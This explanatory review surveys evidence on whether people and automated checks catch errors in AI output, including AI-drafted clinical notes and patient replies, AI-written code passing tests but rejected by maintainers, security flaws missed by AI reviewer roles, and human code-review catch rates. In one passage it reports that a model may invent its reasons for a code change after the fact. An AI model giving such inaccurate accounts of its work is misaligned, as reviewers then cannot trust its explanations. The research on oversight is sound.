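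Reviewers may do less well with the newer tools, which also select what goes in the note. *From authoring to editing* argues that the published evidence on these tools covers time savings and the burden on doctors, but does not show whether doctors catch the errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of British family doctors, 44% of the 141 users said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes, but these reports leave out any errors the doctors missed.

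There is reason to think that reviewers miss some errors in AI-written clinical notes, because the most common errors are omissions. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* tested five tools on simulated consultations, and omissions made up between 74% and 80% of the errors in each tool's notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences that also found more omissions (3.45%) than invented content (1.47%). According to *For the record*, omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

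To be sure of finding an omission, a doctor would need to replay the whole consultation. *For the record* mentions simulations in which doctors took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft. That is too little time to replay a 15-minute consultation, so a doctor working at this pace must rely mostly on memory. People can glance at a picture, but sound and video take time to play, so a full check is slow even when every word is clear.

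An accurate note can also come from a faulty transcript. Four of the five tools in the test produced transcripts, which averaged 13.9 errors per consultation, and about a fifth of these errors carried over into the note. A doctor's approval of the note therefore doesn't show that the transcript is accurate, and a second program that reads the transcript might still act on the errors that were left out of the note.

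### Errors in AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues tested human review of prose in 2025. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors received 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by an AI. Four of the replies contained errors. The doctors could edit every reply before they "sent" it. On average they missed 66.6% of the faulty replies, and only one doctor addressed all four.

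Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four replies. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error. The narrow range gives no sign that the overlooked symptoms were harder to catch than the typo or the outdated advice. This is some evidence against the view that omissions are especially hard to spot, though four errors are too few to settle the matter. The doctors also had the patient's message in front of them, so they could compare it with the reply without relying on memory.

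Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty reply unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited each faulty reply but left the error in. A company that counts edits as proof of careful review would be misled in these cases. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

The experiment was small, and doctors might take more care when a real patient is waiting for the answer. But more than a fifth of the replies contained errors. If errors are rarer in practice, doctors would tend to catch an even smaller share of them, because people miss rare targets more often. The summaries give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the doctors who caught more errors were better judges or simply changed more of what they read.

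Two of the four errors resemble a common weakness of AI drafts, which is missing the clinical context. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care practices that found this often happened. A reply that leaves out a warning can still be polite, fluent and true in every sentence.

### Is output for human senses easy to check?

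People can probably spot an obvious fault in an image, such as a fifth leg on a chair, if they look at the right part of it. But even an expert can miss a large, visible fault while looking for something else. In an experiment described in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average growth, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. Because a gorilla is not a medical finding, the experiment does not measure how often radiologists miss disease.

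Reviewers can find other faults only by comparing the output with something else. The beech chair is wrong only because it does not match the order, and a plausible dose may be wrong only because it differs from what the doctor said. Similarly, the clerk needs the scanned page to be sure of the invoice amount. For such faults, having the original at hand and taking the time to compare it with the output may matter more than whether the output is a picture, a sentence or a database field.

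Some faults in prose are easier for a machine to find than for a person. At least 13 of the 20 doctors let through the typo in the medicine's name. A program that looked up every medicine in a list would flag it, unless the typo produced the name of another medicine. The same program would flag "plantenzorg", but it would accept a stomach bug in place of diabetic ketoacidosis.

A low catch rate for code or data would therefore not by itself show that people review output worse when machines use it. Programmers who found only a third of the faults in AI-written code would be doing about as well as the doctors did with short messages in plain English.

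## What compilers and tests let through

AI-written code usually has to pass several machine checks before anyone relies on it. A parser checks its grammar, a type checker compares the kinds of value it uses, a test suite runs it on sample inputs, and a static analyser searches it for known dangers. Suppose the furniture supplier asks an AI to write a function (a named piece of code) that calculates the price of an order. The supplier takes 5% off orders of ten chairs or more.

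### What each check can detect

A parser breaks code into its grammatical parts and stops with an error if it can't. It will always find a bracket that the AI forgot to close. But it does not check what the names in the code refer to, so Python's parser accepts this function:

```python
def order_total(price, chairs):
    if chairs >= 10:
        return prise * chairs * 0.95
    return price * chairs
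```

The AI has misspelled "price" in the third line. Orders for eight chairs work, but the program crashes the first time somebody orders ten. The crash is obvious when it happens, but that may be months after the code went into use. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a function by GPT-3.5 that also parses but crashes on some inputs, because it applies a text operation to labels that can also be numbers.

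A type checker works out what type of value each part of the code holds and whether the operations suit it. In Java and Rust the compiler does this, while Python programmers can run a separate tool. It would report the misspelled name, and it would reject an order for "ten" chairs in words. Like a schema, though, it compares types and not amounts:

```python
def order_total(price: float, chairs: int) -> float:
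    if chairs >= 10:
        return price * chairs * 0.05
    return price * chairs
```

This version charges 5% of the price instead of taking 5% off, so ten chairs at €230 each cost €115 instead of €2,185. All the types are right. Defining separate types for euros and cents prevents some unit mix-ups, but it would not help here.

A test with an order for 20 chairs would expose this mistake, but not the one in the next version:

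```python
def order_total(price: float, chairs: int) -> float:
    if chairs > 10:
        return price * chairs * 0.95
    return price * chairs
```

If the test suite tries orders of 8 and 20 chairs, this function passes, but a customer who orders exactly 10 pays €115 too much. A computer could try every possible order in a few seconds, but somebody would still have to supply the correct price for each one. Anyone with a reliable way to do that would have little need for the function.

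A static analyser reads code without running it and looks for patterns that its makers know to be risky, such as a stranger's text inside a database command. It can therefore find faults on inputs that no test tries. It can't find all of them. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has a given flaw in its behavior. Some flaws also depend on facts outside the code:

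```python
def show_invoice(number):
    return database.find("invoices", number)
```

If the supplier's website uses this function without any other check, a customer can read another company's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address. The two lines don't look dangerous, and they would be fine in a program that only the supplier's accountant uses.

### How much faulty code fails loudly

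Unless a test catches it, a wrong answer is a silent failure, unlike a compile error or a crash. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), Jha and Jha gave two models 315 problems from programming contests and sorted the failed solutions:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 80 | 183 |
| Invalid code | 31 | 6 |
| Crash | 3 | 10 |
| Too slow | 1 | 0 |
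| All failures | 115 | 199 |

Programs that ran but gave wrong answers made up 70% of Claude's failures and 92% of GPT-4o's. The difference probably has little to do with programming ability. The researchers had asked for a written plan and proof before the code, and they attribute most of Claude's invalid programs to formatting mistakes caused by that request. When they asked for code alone, Claude produced 9 invalid programs among 119 failures, so wrong answers would make up about 90% of its failures if crashes stayed as rare. The researchers ran at most three tests on each solution, so some that passed may also be wrong.

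*Idea First, Code Later* (2026) also found that wrong answers were the most common type of failure for every model tested, and that compile errors made up a small share of failures for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But contest problems require clever algorithms, so wrong answers may be more common there than in everyday code.

The programming language also matters. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected 86,726 loud failures from seven mostly small or older models: 52,669 programs that did not compile and 34,057 that crashed. The models attempted the same problems in four languages, and 23,416 of the Rust programs failed to compile, compared with 6,996 of the Java programs. Rust's stricter compiler can report faults that would be silent in other languages. But the Rust programs also crashed most often, so the models may simply have been worse at writing Rust.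 Nogueira and colleagues left out wrong answers because identifying them requires judging what the program is supposed to do.

A coding agent, which edits and runs code by itself, receives error messages and can repair the faults behind them before it hands over its work. The remaining faults should therefore mostly be ones that produce no error message. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with tests that a patch (a change to the code) has to pass. Four models attempted each task five times. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but only 44% of its runs passed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet submitted one in 97% of runs and passed in 65%, so about a third of its patches were wrong. A company that monitored only whether the agent had finished would not have detected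 these failures.

Running the agent again and comparing the results might not have helped either. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a wrong patch all five times. The five patches were much more alike than patches for unrelated tasks. Mehta takes this as a sign that the model misread the problem the same way each time, but any patches for the same bug would have something in common. Telling GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before editing anything did not change its pass rate of 44%.

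### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

In these experiments a patch counts as right if it passes the project's tests. In March 2026 METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, asked whether maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, would agree. It had four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review. The changes came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and covered 95 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change.

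The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Since maintainers evidently disagree about good patches too, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24.2 percentage points below their scores from the tests, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of these models' test-passing changes, even allowing for disagreement among maintainers.

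The maintainers could reject a change because it didn't solve the problem or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because of its quality, which included long-winded code and departures from the project's style. Their rejections therefore don't mean that half of the changes gave wrong results. Untidy code can run as well as tidy code, although it may lead to mistakes when somebody edits it later.

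Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes differed between models. They found more functional faults in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's test-passing changes than in those of its predecessor. Claude 4 Opus failed fewer tests, but maintainers rejected many of the additional passing changes for their quality alone. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, stresses that many rejections were for basic functional errors. The share of test-passing changes with functional faults is therefore well above zero but below the half in the headline. Small matters of taste don't explain the whole gap, because METR found much the same result when it counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% ready. About 85% of the human patches met that standard.

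METR points out several limits. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after review, so better instructions might remove many of the faults. The problems were old, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. The maintainers also could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR instead told them the changes had passed an automated grader, which may have made them less suspicious and led them to miss some functional faults.

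*SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to the same benchmark and examined 100 agent-written patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. The logic was wrong in 47 of them, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. Boundary mistakes, like the one about exactly ten chairs, accounted for only about 7%.

It is unclear whether newer models have narrowed the gap between passing tests and writing patches that maintainers would accept. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a June 2026 benchmark that directly assesses whether a maintainer would merge a patch. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with maintainers' criteria for correct behavior and style. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the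 hardest tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. These scores are low partly because Cognition chose hard tasks, and they do not distinguish patches that failed the tests from patches that passed but were unfit to merge. Both models now have successors.

### Security flaws in working code

Security flaws can easily get past tests because a flawed program can still do everything its ordinary users ask of it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* looked for such flaws in the output of seven agent frameworks, programs that organise one or more AI models to carry out a task. The frameworks attempted 150 Python tasks that called for secure code, which gave 1,030 usable runs. Automatic security checks flagged 252 of the results that parsed and passed their tests. The researchers inspected these by hand, dismissed 82 as false alarms and confirmed 170 as silent security failures.

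In 82 of the 170 cases (48.2%), the agent omitted a protection that the task needed. Often it renamed variables or checked the input's length but kept the dangerous command. In 52 cases (30.6%), the agent introduced a new flaw, such as a password written into the code. In the other 36 (21.2%), it added an inadequate protection. One agent tried to confine users to a folder by comparing file paths as plain text. If such a check allows every path beginning with "/invoices", it also allows "/invoices-private". Inadequate protections scored highest on average for how easily an attacker could exploit them, and they may mislead a reviewer who sees a protection and assumes that it works.

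Four of the frameworks divide the work among AI roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. They accounted for 115 of the failures, and in at least 87 of those a reviewer role let the flaw through. In one case, the plan did not restrict which files users could open, the engineer followed it, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it was complete. The study counted only flaws in the final output, so it would exclude any that a reviewer caught and the engineer repaired, and the AI reviewers' catch rate is therefore unknown. Newer reviewers have a similar weakness. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), the Claude 5.5 models accepted fewer plausible but wrong patches at a higher effort setting, but still accepted many.

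The 170 failures were 16.5% of the runs, but this rate does not describe current systems. Every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose tasks to find many kinds of flaw rather than to represent ordinary work. They also found only the flaws that their automatic checks flagged.

Such checks can miss many flaws. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared two widely used static analysers with human judgments of 1,080 pieces of code by GPT-4o. Reviewers checked each piece for one specific weakness and found it in 39% of them. CodeQL caught 34% of the flawed pieces and Semgrep caught 54%, but Semgrep also wrongly flagged about 32% of the sound pieces, compared with 11% for CodeQL. Semgrep caught more flaws only because it flagged more code. It was worse at telling flawed code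 from sound code, with a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.6 compared with 0.8 for CodeQL.

A company could run both tools and review everything either one flags. The two tools overlapped on 30% of the flawed pieces, so together they caught 58%. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 70%.

### Tests that reject sound code

Tests can also raise false alarms. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends using it.

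Some of the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected many working solutions. Others covered too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers found this problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. Tasks could also be broken because the description was misleading or left out requirements. OpenAI explains that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may not suit a different solution to the same problem.

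False alarms seem to be rarer when people have screened the tests, as they did for SWE-bench Verified. METR's maintainers reviewed some patches that had failed those tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. Making tests stricter can reintroduce false alarms. In *SWE-ABS*, 53 of the 500 strengthened test suites required behavior specific to the official solution.

AI agents now write many tests. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 619 tasks. They ran these tests on 82,579 patches, which they had already sorted into correct and wrong using each task's official tests. The table gives the results for four models, with approximate d′ values calculated from the two rates.

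| | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 1.4 |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests caught the most wrong patches, but they failed to accept about half of the correct ones. They had the lowest d′ of the four, so their high catch rate reflects strictness more than good judgment about what to test. GPT-5.6-sol still did best on the hardest measure, with 9.2% of tasks where its tests reproduced the original problem and judged every patch correctly. Lu and colleagues had removed the easiest tasks, so agents would probably do better on ordinary ones.

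One of the tasks concerned Caddy, a web server that failed to start if its owner listed several network addresses in a particular setting. GPT-5.6-sol's test didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch that those tests reject. It also required an error message when the list was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. The bug report mentioned neither the order nor empty lists, so it is debatable whether the first patch was wrong.

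AI-written tests can also be too weak to detect anything. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), researchers replaced the body of a function that processes e-mail with a line that returns zero. GPT-5.4's test still passed because it tried only a case where zero is the right answer. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) found critical flaws in 10.3% of a sample of tests that Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had written for one project, but in only 3.7% of those by later models.

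*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents made to speed up programs. In 17 of 28 merged changes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they were no evidence that the change had worked. A company can easily find such tests by running them on the old code, where a test of the fix should fail. But this check would not have exposed the problems with the Caddy test, which failed on the old code and passed on the official fix.

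## How well people find faults by reading code

A change that passes its tests may then go to a human reviewer, who often reads the code without running it. Here is the furniture supplier's price function again, this time with the correct discount for orders of ten chairs or more:

```python
def order_total(price: float, chairs: int) -> float:
    if chairs >= 10:
        return price * chairs * 0.95
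    return price * chairs
```

To judge this function, a reviewer has to know whether the supplier wants the discount to start at ten chairs or at eleven, and she can't learn that from the code. If she works out the rule from the code instead of looking it up, the code will always seem right.

She also has to trace what happens when the program runs, including in parts that the change doesn't touch. Suppose the website already takes 5% off the price before it calls this function. Each piece of code is right by itself, but together they apply the discount twice, so ten chairs at €230 each cost €2,075.75 instead of €2,185.

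Other faults come from missing code. The function accepts an order for −4 chairs and returns a total of −€920. If the website treats negative totals as refunds, a customer can collect €920 by placing this order. No line is wrong, so the reviewer has to think of the missing check.

A reviewer can ask a colleague what a code change was meant to do. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), who developed review tools with working programmers, say in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* that this works less well with an AI, because a model may invent its reasons after the fact. AI-written changes also tend to be larger, and models present the risky and harmless parts with the same confidence. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) suggests having agents record what they were trying to do and which options they ruled out. Such a record would help reviewers understand the intent, but it would omit any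 check the agent never considered.

### Catch rates for planted faults

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' holidays. The code had two versions, each with a planted flaw. In one, much like the order for −4 chairs, employees could buy a negative number of extra days off, and the company would pay them for it. The other allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a field meant for something else, such as an employee number, and the program runs it. Participants did not know that the study was about security.

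Of the 80 people whose code contained the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the other 66 (21%) found the flaw in their version, an unchecked number of days. Both flaws arise because the code uses whatever the user enters without checking it, and a similar check would fix either one. But SQL injection is a textbook example with a recognisable pattern, and several participants said that was why they spotted it. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug that affected an unusual case, and 76 of the 146 participants (52%) found it.

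The researchers then told participants that the code had a security flaw, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number found that. Nobody found the ordinary bug on the second look, perhaps because they were now searching only for security flaws. Eight people said afterwards that they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the security flaw.

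*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether asking for a security review from the start helps. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered new users of a website. The code had two flaws. It copied users' login details into a log file whenever the database reported an error, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. All participants were asked to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. One group received no other instructions, and three groups were asked to look for security problems. Of those three, one also received a general checklist of 22 items, and another received a checklist of 7 items that all applied to this code. Both checklists covered the two flaws.

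| Instructions | People | Found login details in log | Found weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper gives the last percentage as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%. It also reports that people instructed to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a flaw. That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are flaws found divided by flaws missed. People found 8 flaws and missed 58 without the instruction, and found 127 and missed 107 with it, which makes the odds about 8.6 times as high. The catch rate rose from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as high, which is still a very large effect for one added instruction.

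The checklists made no significant difference. The short one included a relevant item, but 22 of the 41 people given it missed the login details in the log. The only person who found this flaw without instructions worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

Both experiments recorded whether people found the planted flaws, so the instruction may also have produced more false alarms. A greater readiness to report flaws may explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it, because participants had to identify the actual flaw. Participants were also volunteers who had no stake in the code and knew it less well than developers who review their own project's code. Most people who opened either experiment's website did not finish.

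Without special instructions, catch rates ranged from 3% to 65% depending on the fault. The doctors who checked AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a third of the faulty ones, which is within this range. The experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but they give no sign that code is always harder to review than prose. Catch rates differed greatly by kind of fault even among people who read nearly the same code.

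### When reviewers think an AI wrote the code

The researchers themselves wrote the code in both of these experiments. More recent experiments have studied how people review code they believe an AI wrote, but mostly measure something other than fault detection.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. Reviewers looked at a passage for longer when it had the label. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a complex 25-line passage, but the label made little difference on very short ones. Many reviewers said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length as across unlabelled code, which suggests that they did not read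 it more closely.

The label also showed the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the reviewers said they had used it. Some went back and forth between the instruction and the code to see whether they matched. The extra time may therefore come from usefully checking the code against its stated intent rather than from distrust of AI. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers deliberately did not score how many faults the reviewers found, so the experiment measures only attention.

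Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, studied which patches people prefer. They recruited 111 students and 14 professionals, and analysed answers from 93 of the 125. For each of four security flaws, participants chose the better of two patches that both passed the relevant tests. The researchers then told them that a human had written one patch and an AI the other, although AI models had written all the patches, and let them change their choice. Participants abandoned their choice in 32 of 186 cases (17.2%) when told that an AI had written the patch they chose, and in 12 of 186 (6.5%) when told that a human had.

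Students account for this whole difference. The 14 professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either label, though the group was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The experiment did not plant a fault in one of the patches, so a switch does not show whether someone found or missed one. Someone who distrusts AI may reject sound AI-written code as readily as faulty code.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained a total of eight planted bugs. Participants also saw the code author's job title and whether the author had used AI. Only the job title biased their ratings of the code. These ratings don't show how many of the eight bugs a reviewer found. METR's maintainers judged real AI-written changes with no planted faults, so their verdicts don't provide a catch rate either.

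*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested how well developers find planted faults in code with an AI's help. Some reviewed the code unaided, some started from a review by ChatGPT, and some from a review that listed every planted fault. Those given the full list usually kept all of it. Those given ChatGPT's review found no more planted faults than the unaided developers, and hardly any that ChatGPT had not listed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes what is probably the same experiment, and adds that developers with an AI's review found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and saved no time. Missing the faults that ChatGPT left out looks like the automation bias that radiologists show when an AI leaves a tumour unmarked.

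There is therefore little direct evidence on how many faults people catch in AI-written code. The figures of 3% to 65% are a rough guide at best, because AI-written code may contain different faults, especially after an agent has repaired the obvious ones.

### How much code people review

GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code, records who comments on each pull request in a public project. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in projects with at least some following. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and a person visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

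These figures include proposals that maintainers never accepted, so they don't measure the share of AI-written code that went into use unread. Duma and colleagues also count a change as unreviewed if a maintainer read and approved it without leaving a comment.

The low overall rate of 16% seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. In the other projects, a person visibly took part in about 10% of the agents' pull requests.

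About 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 2% of their comments on changes by people. Most of the other comments count as human review, but this category includes remarks such as "thanks". A company that treats human comments as evidence of oversight would therefore overestimate how often someone assessed the code.

In some projects, agents' changes face a stricter barrier than human ones. *Merged, Not Measured* compared pull requests in five projects, where nearly all the agents' changes came from one product, Devin. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' changes and 53% of the human ones, and maintainers merged almost all approved changes of both kinds. Among changes without that approval, 61% of the human ones were merged, usually by the people who wrote them, but only 12% of the agents'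 were. These rates imply that about 36% of the merged human changes had no approval from a second person, compared with 19% of the merged agent changes. If an agent can't merge its own work, someone at least has to merge it, although that person may not have read the code.

Reviewing AI-written code may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code had more problems.

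Evidence from inside companies comes largely from vendors. Osmani repeats figures from Faros AI, which sells products in this market and collected data on 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. It is unclear from Osmani's summary whether the second figure refers to the number of unreviewed merges or their share, and the number could have risen without the share rising because the teams also merged more changes overall. Osmani also reports that only 16% of Anthropic's pull requests received a substantive review before the company introduced its own AI reviewer. Anthropic sells that reviewer, so it also has an interest in the comparison.

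### Reverts and faults that stay in the code

If reviewers miss many faults, some should show up later. One sign of a missed fault is a revert, in which developers undo a commit (a saved set of changes). *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of commits by Claude Code, compared with 1.6% of human commits. They also reverted commits by the agent Aider less often than human commits, but reverted commits by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than human commits.

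Low revert rates are some evidence that AI-written changes do not cause many obvious problems. They do not rule out many unnoticed faults, because a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem and chooses to undo the whole change instead of repairing it. For example, if a change made the supplier's website overcharge customers who ordered exactly ten chairs without anyone noticing, nobody would revert that change.

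In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used static analysers to find problems instead of relying on people to notice them. They ran the analysers on code before and after each of about 302,600 AI-written commits, then checked whether the problems that appeared were still in the project's latest version. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 464,900 problems they could follow, 22.7% remained in the latest version.

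Surprisingly, older problems were about as likely to remain as newer ones. About 21% of the problems from the last three months remained, compared with about 23% of those from more than nine months ago. Developers may remove most problems early and seldom get to the rest, although the older and newer commits may also come from different projects and tools.

The 22.7% is not a silent failure rate. About 89% of the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but usually don't change what it does. Only 6.0% concerned correctness and 4.7% security. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 14% of the reported problems were not real. A problem also counts as gone if someone rewrote the file for an unrelated reason. The count leaves out faults that static analysers miss, such as a discount that starts at the wrong number of chairs.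 Liu and colleagues did not follow human-written code for comparison.

More than four-fifths of the correctness problems were names that the code used but never defined, like the misspelled "prise" in the earlier version of the supplier's function. In one popular project, Devin added a call that used an undefined name and would crash whenever that line ran. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Any reviewer who traced that line could have found the fault, and a free tool could have found it in seconds. Faults like this one probably get through because nobody looked closely, or nobody ran the tool and acted on its report, rather than because people are unable to find them.

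### Lack of ability or lack of time and instructions

Reviewers might miss faults because they can't recognise them, or because nobody asks them to look or they don't have time. In the experiments by Braz and colleagues, some people found a flaw only when they knew to look for one, which helps to separate these explanations.

Asking people to think about security roughly halved the misses for three of the four security flaws. The evidence is clearest for the SQL injection, because the same people looked twice and 13 of the 28 who had missed it found it the second time. The estimates for the other two flaws come from comparing separate groups. The share of people who missed the login details in the log was 97% without instructions and 54% with the instruction alone. For the weak password protection, the shares were 79% and 39%. For the unchecked number of days, the warning eliminated only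 7 of 52 misses, or about an eighth.

So a large share of the misses came from reviewers who could have found the flaw but were looking for something else. One participant admitted checking the code's structure and readability but not its security. This habit is common. Khojah and colleagues cite research showing that most changes made after code review concern structure and documentation, and Braz and colleagues cite a study in which only about 1% of review comments on Google's Chromium browser concerned possible security flaws. Instructions also affect people who write code. In an experiment with 40 students that Braz and colleagues describe, none of those given an ordinary task description stored passwords securely, while 12 of those asked for a secure solution made some attempt to do so.

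Automated checks may make reviewers even less likely to look for wrong behavior. In an experiment by Iannone and colleagues, professionals explaining their choice of patch cited security less often than students did, and good coding practice more often. The researchers suggest that the professionals took correctness for granted because the patches had passed their tests. The group was small, but if this explanation is right, reviewers may stop looking for wrong behavior once code passes its tests, when the only such faults left are those the tests missed. A company could counter this by telling reviewers what the tests do not cover.

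The misses that remained after the instruction are better evidence of limited ability. Many people who missed the weak password protection said they lacked the knowledge, and someone who has never heard that MD5 is unsafe cannot work it out from the name. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the planted flaw, which also suggests that skill matters. The checklist results are harder to interpret, because the checklists pointed people to the right kind of problem but did not improve the results. Perhaps some participants ticked the items without tracing the code.

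More time probably helps with some faults and not with others. In the 2022 experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the login details in the log, but time spent was not reliably linked to finding the weak password protection. A plausible reason is that finding the login details requires following data through the program, while spotting the weak protection depends on already knowing about MD5. People who took longer may also simply have been more careful. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), which collected developers' own accounts of working with AI, found that some faults did not show up when the code ran and were caught only by people who had set aside time to read it. One experienced developer recalled skipping a careful review because the AI's summary of the change sounded so confident.

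Better instructions and more reviewing also increase each other's effect. Suppose, for illustration, that people review 16% of an agent's changes, as in Duma and colleagues' data, and catch 12% of the security flaws in them, as the reviewers without instructions did. They would catch about 2% of all the security flaws. Asking them to focus on security would raise this to about 9%, and having them read every change without that instruction would raise it to 12%. Doing both would raise it to 54%, if they still read as carefully with six times as much to read.

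## Wrong values in correctly formatted data

A reviewer can at least read code to see how it calculates a price, but a database record contains only the price. To find out whether that price is right, the reviewer has to compare it with the source, which a schema check does not do.

### How software enforces a schema

The simplest method is to include the schema in the AI's instructions, check the reply afterwards and ask again if it doesn't match. AI companies also offer a stricter method called constrained decoding, which Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) describe in *ExtractBench*, a test of how well models turn PDF documents into structured data.

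A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few characters. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and software picks one of the likely ones. With constrained decoding, the AI company first translates the schema into rules for which tokens may come next. The software then discards all the others before it picks. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and V is the set of tokens that the rules permit, the new probability is

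q(t) = p(t) / P(V) for tokens in V, and 0 for all others

where P(V) is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens.

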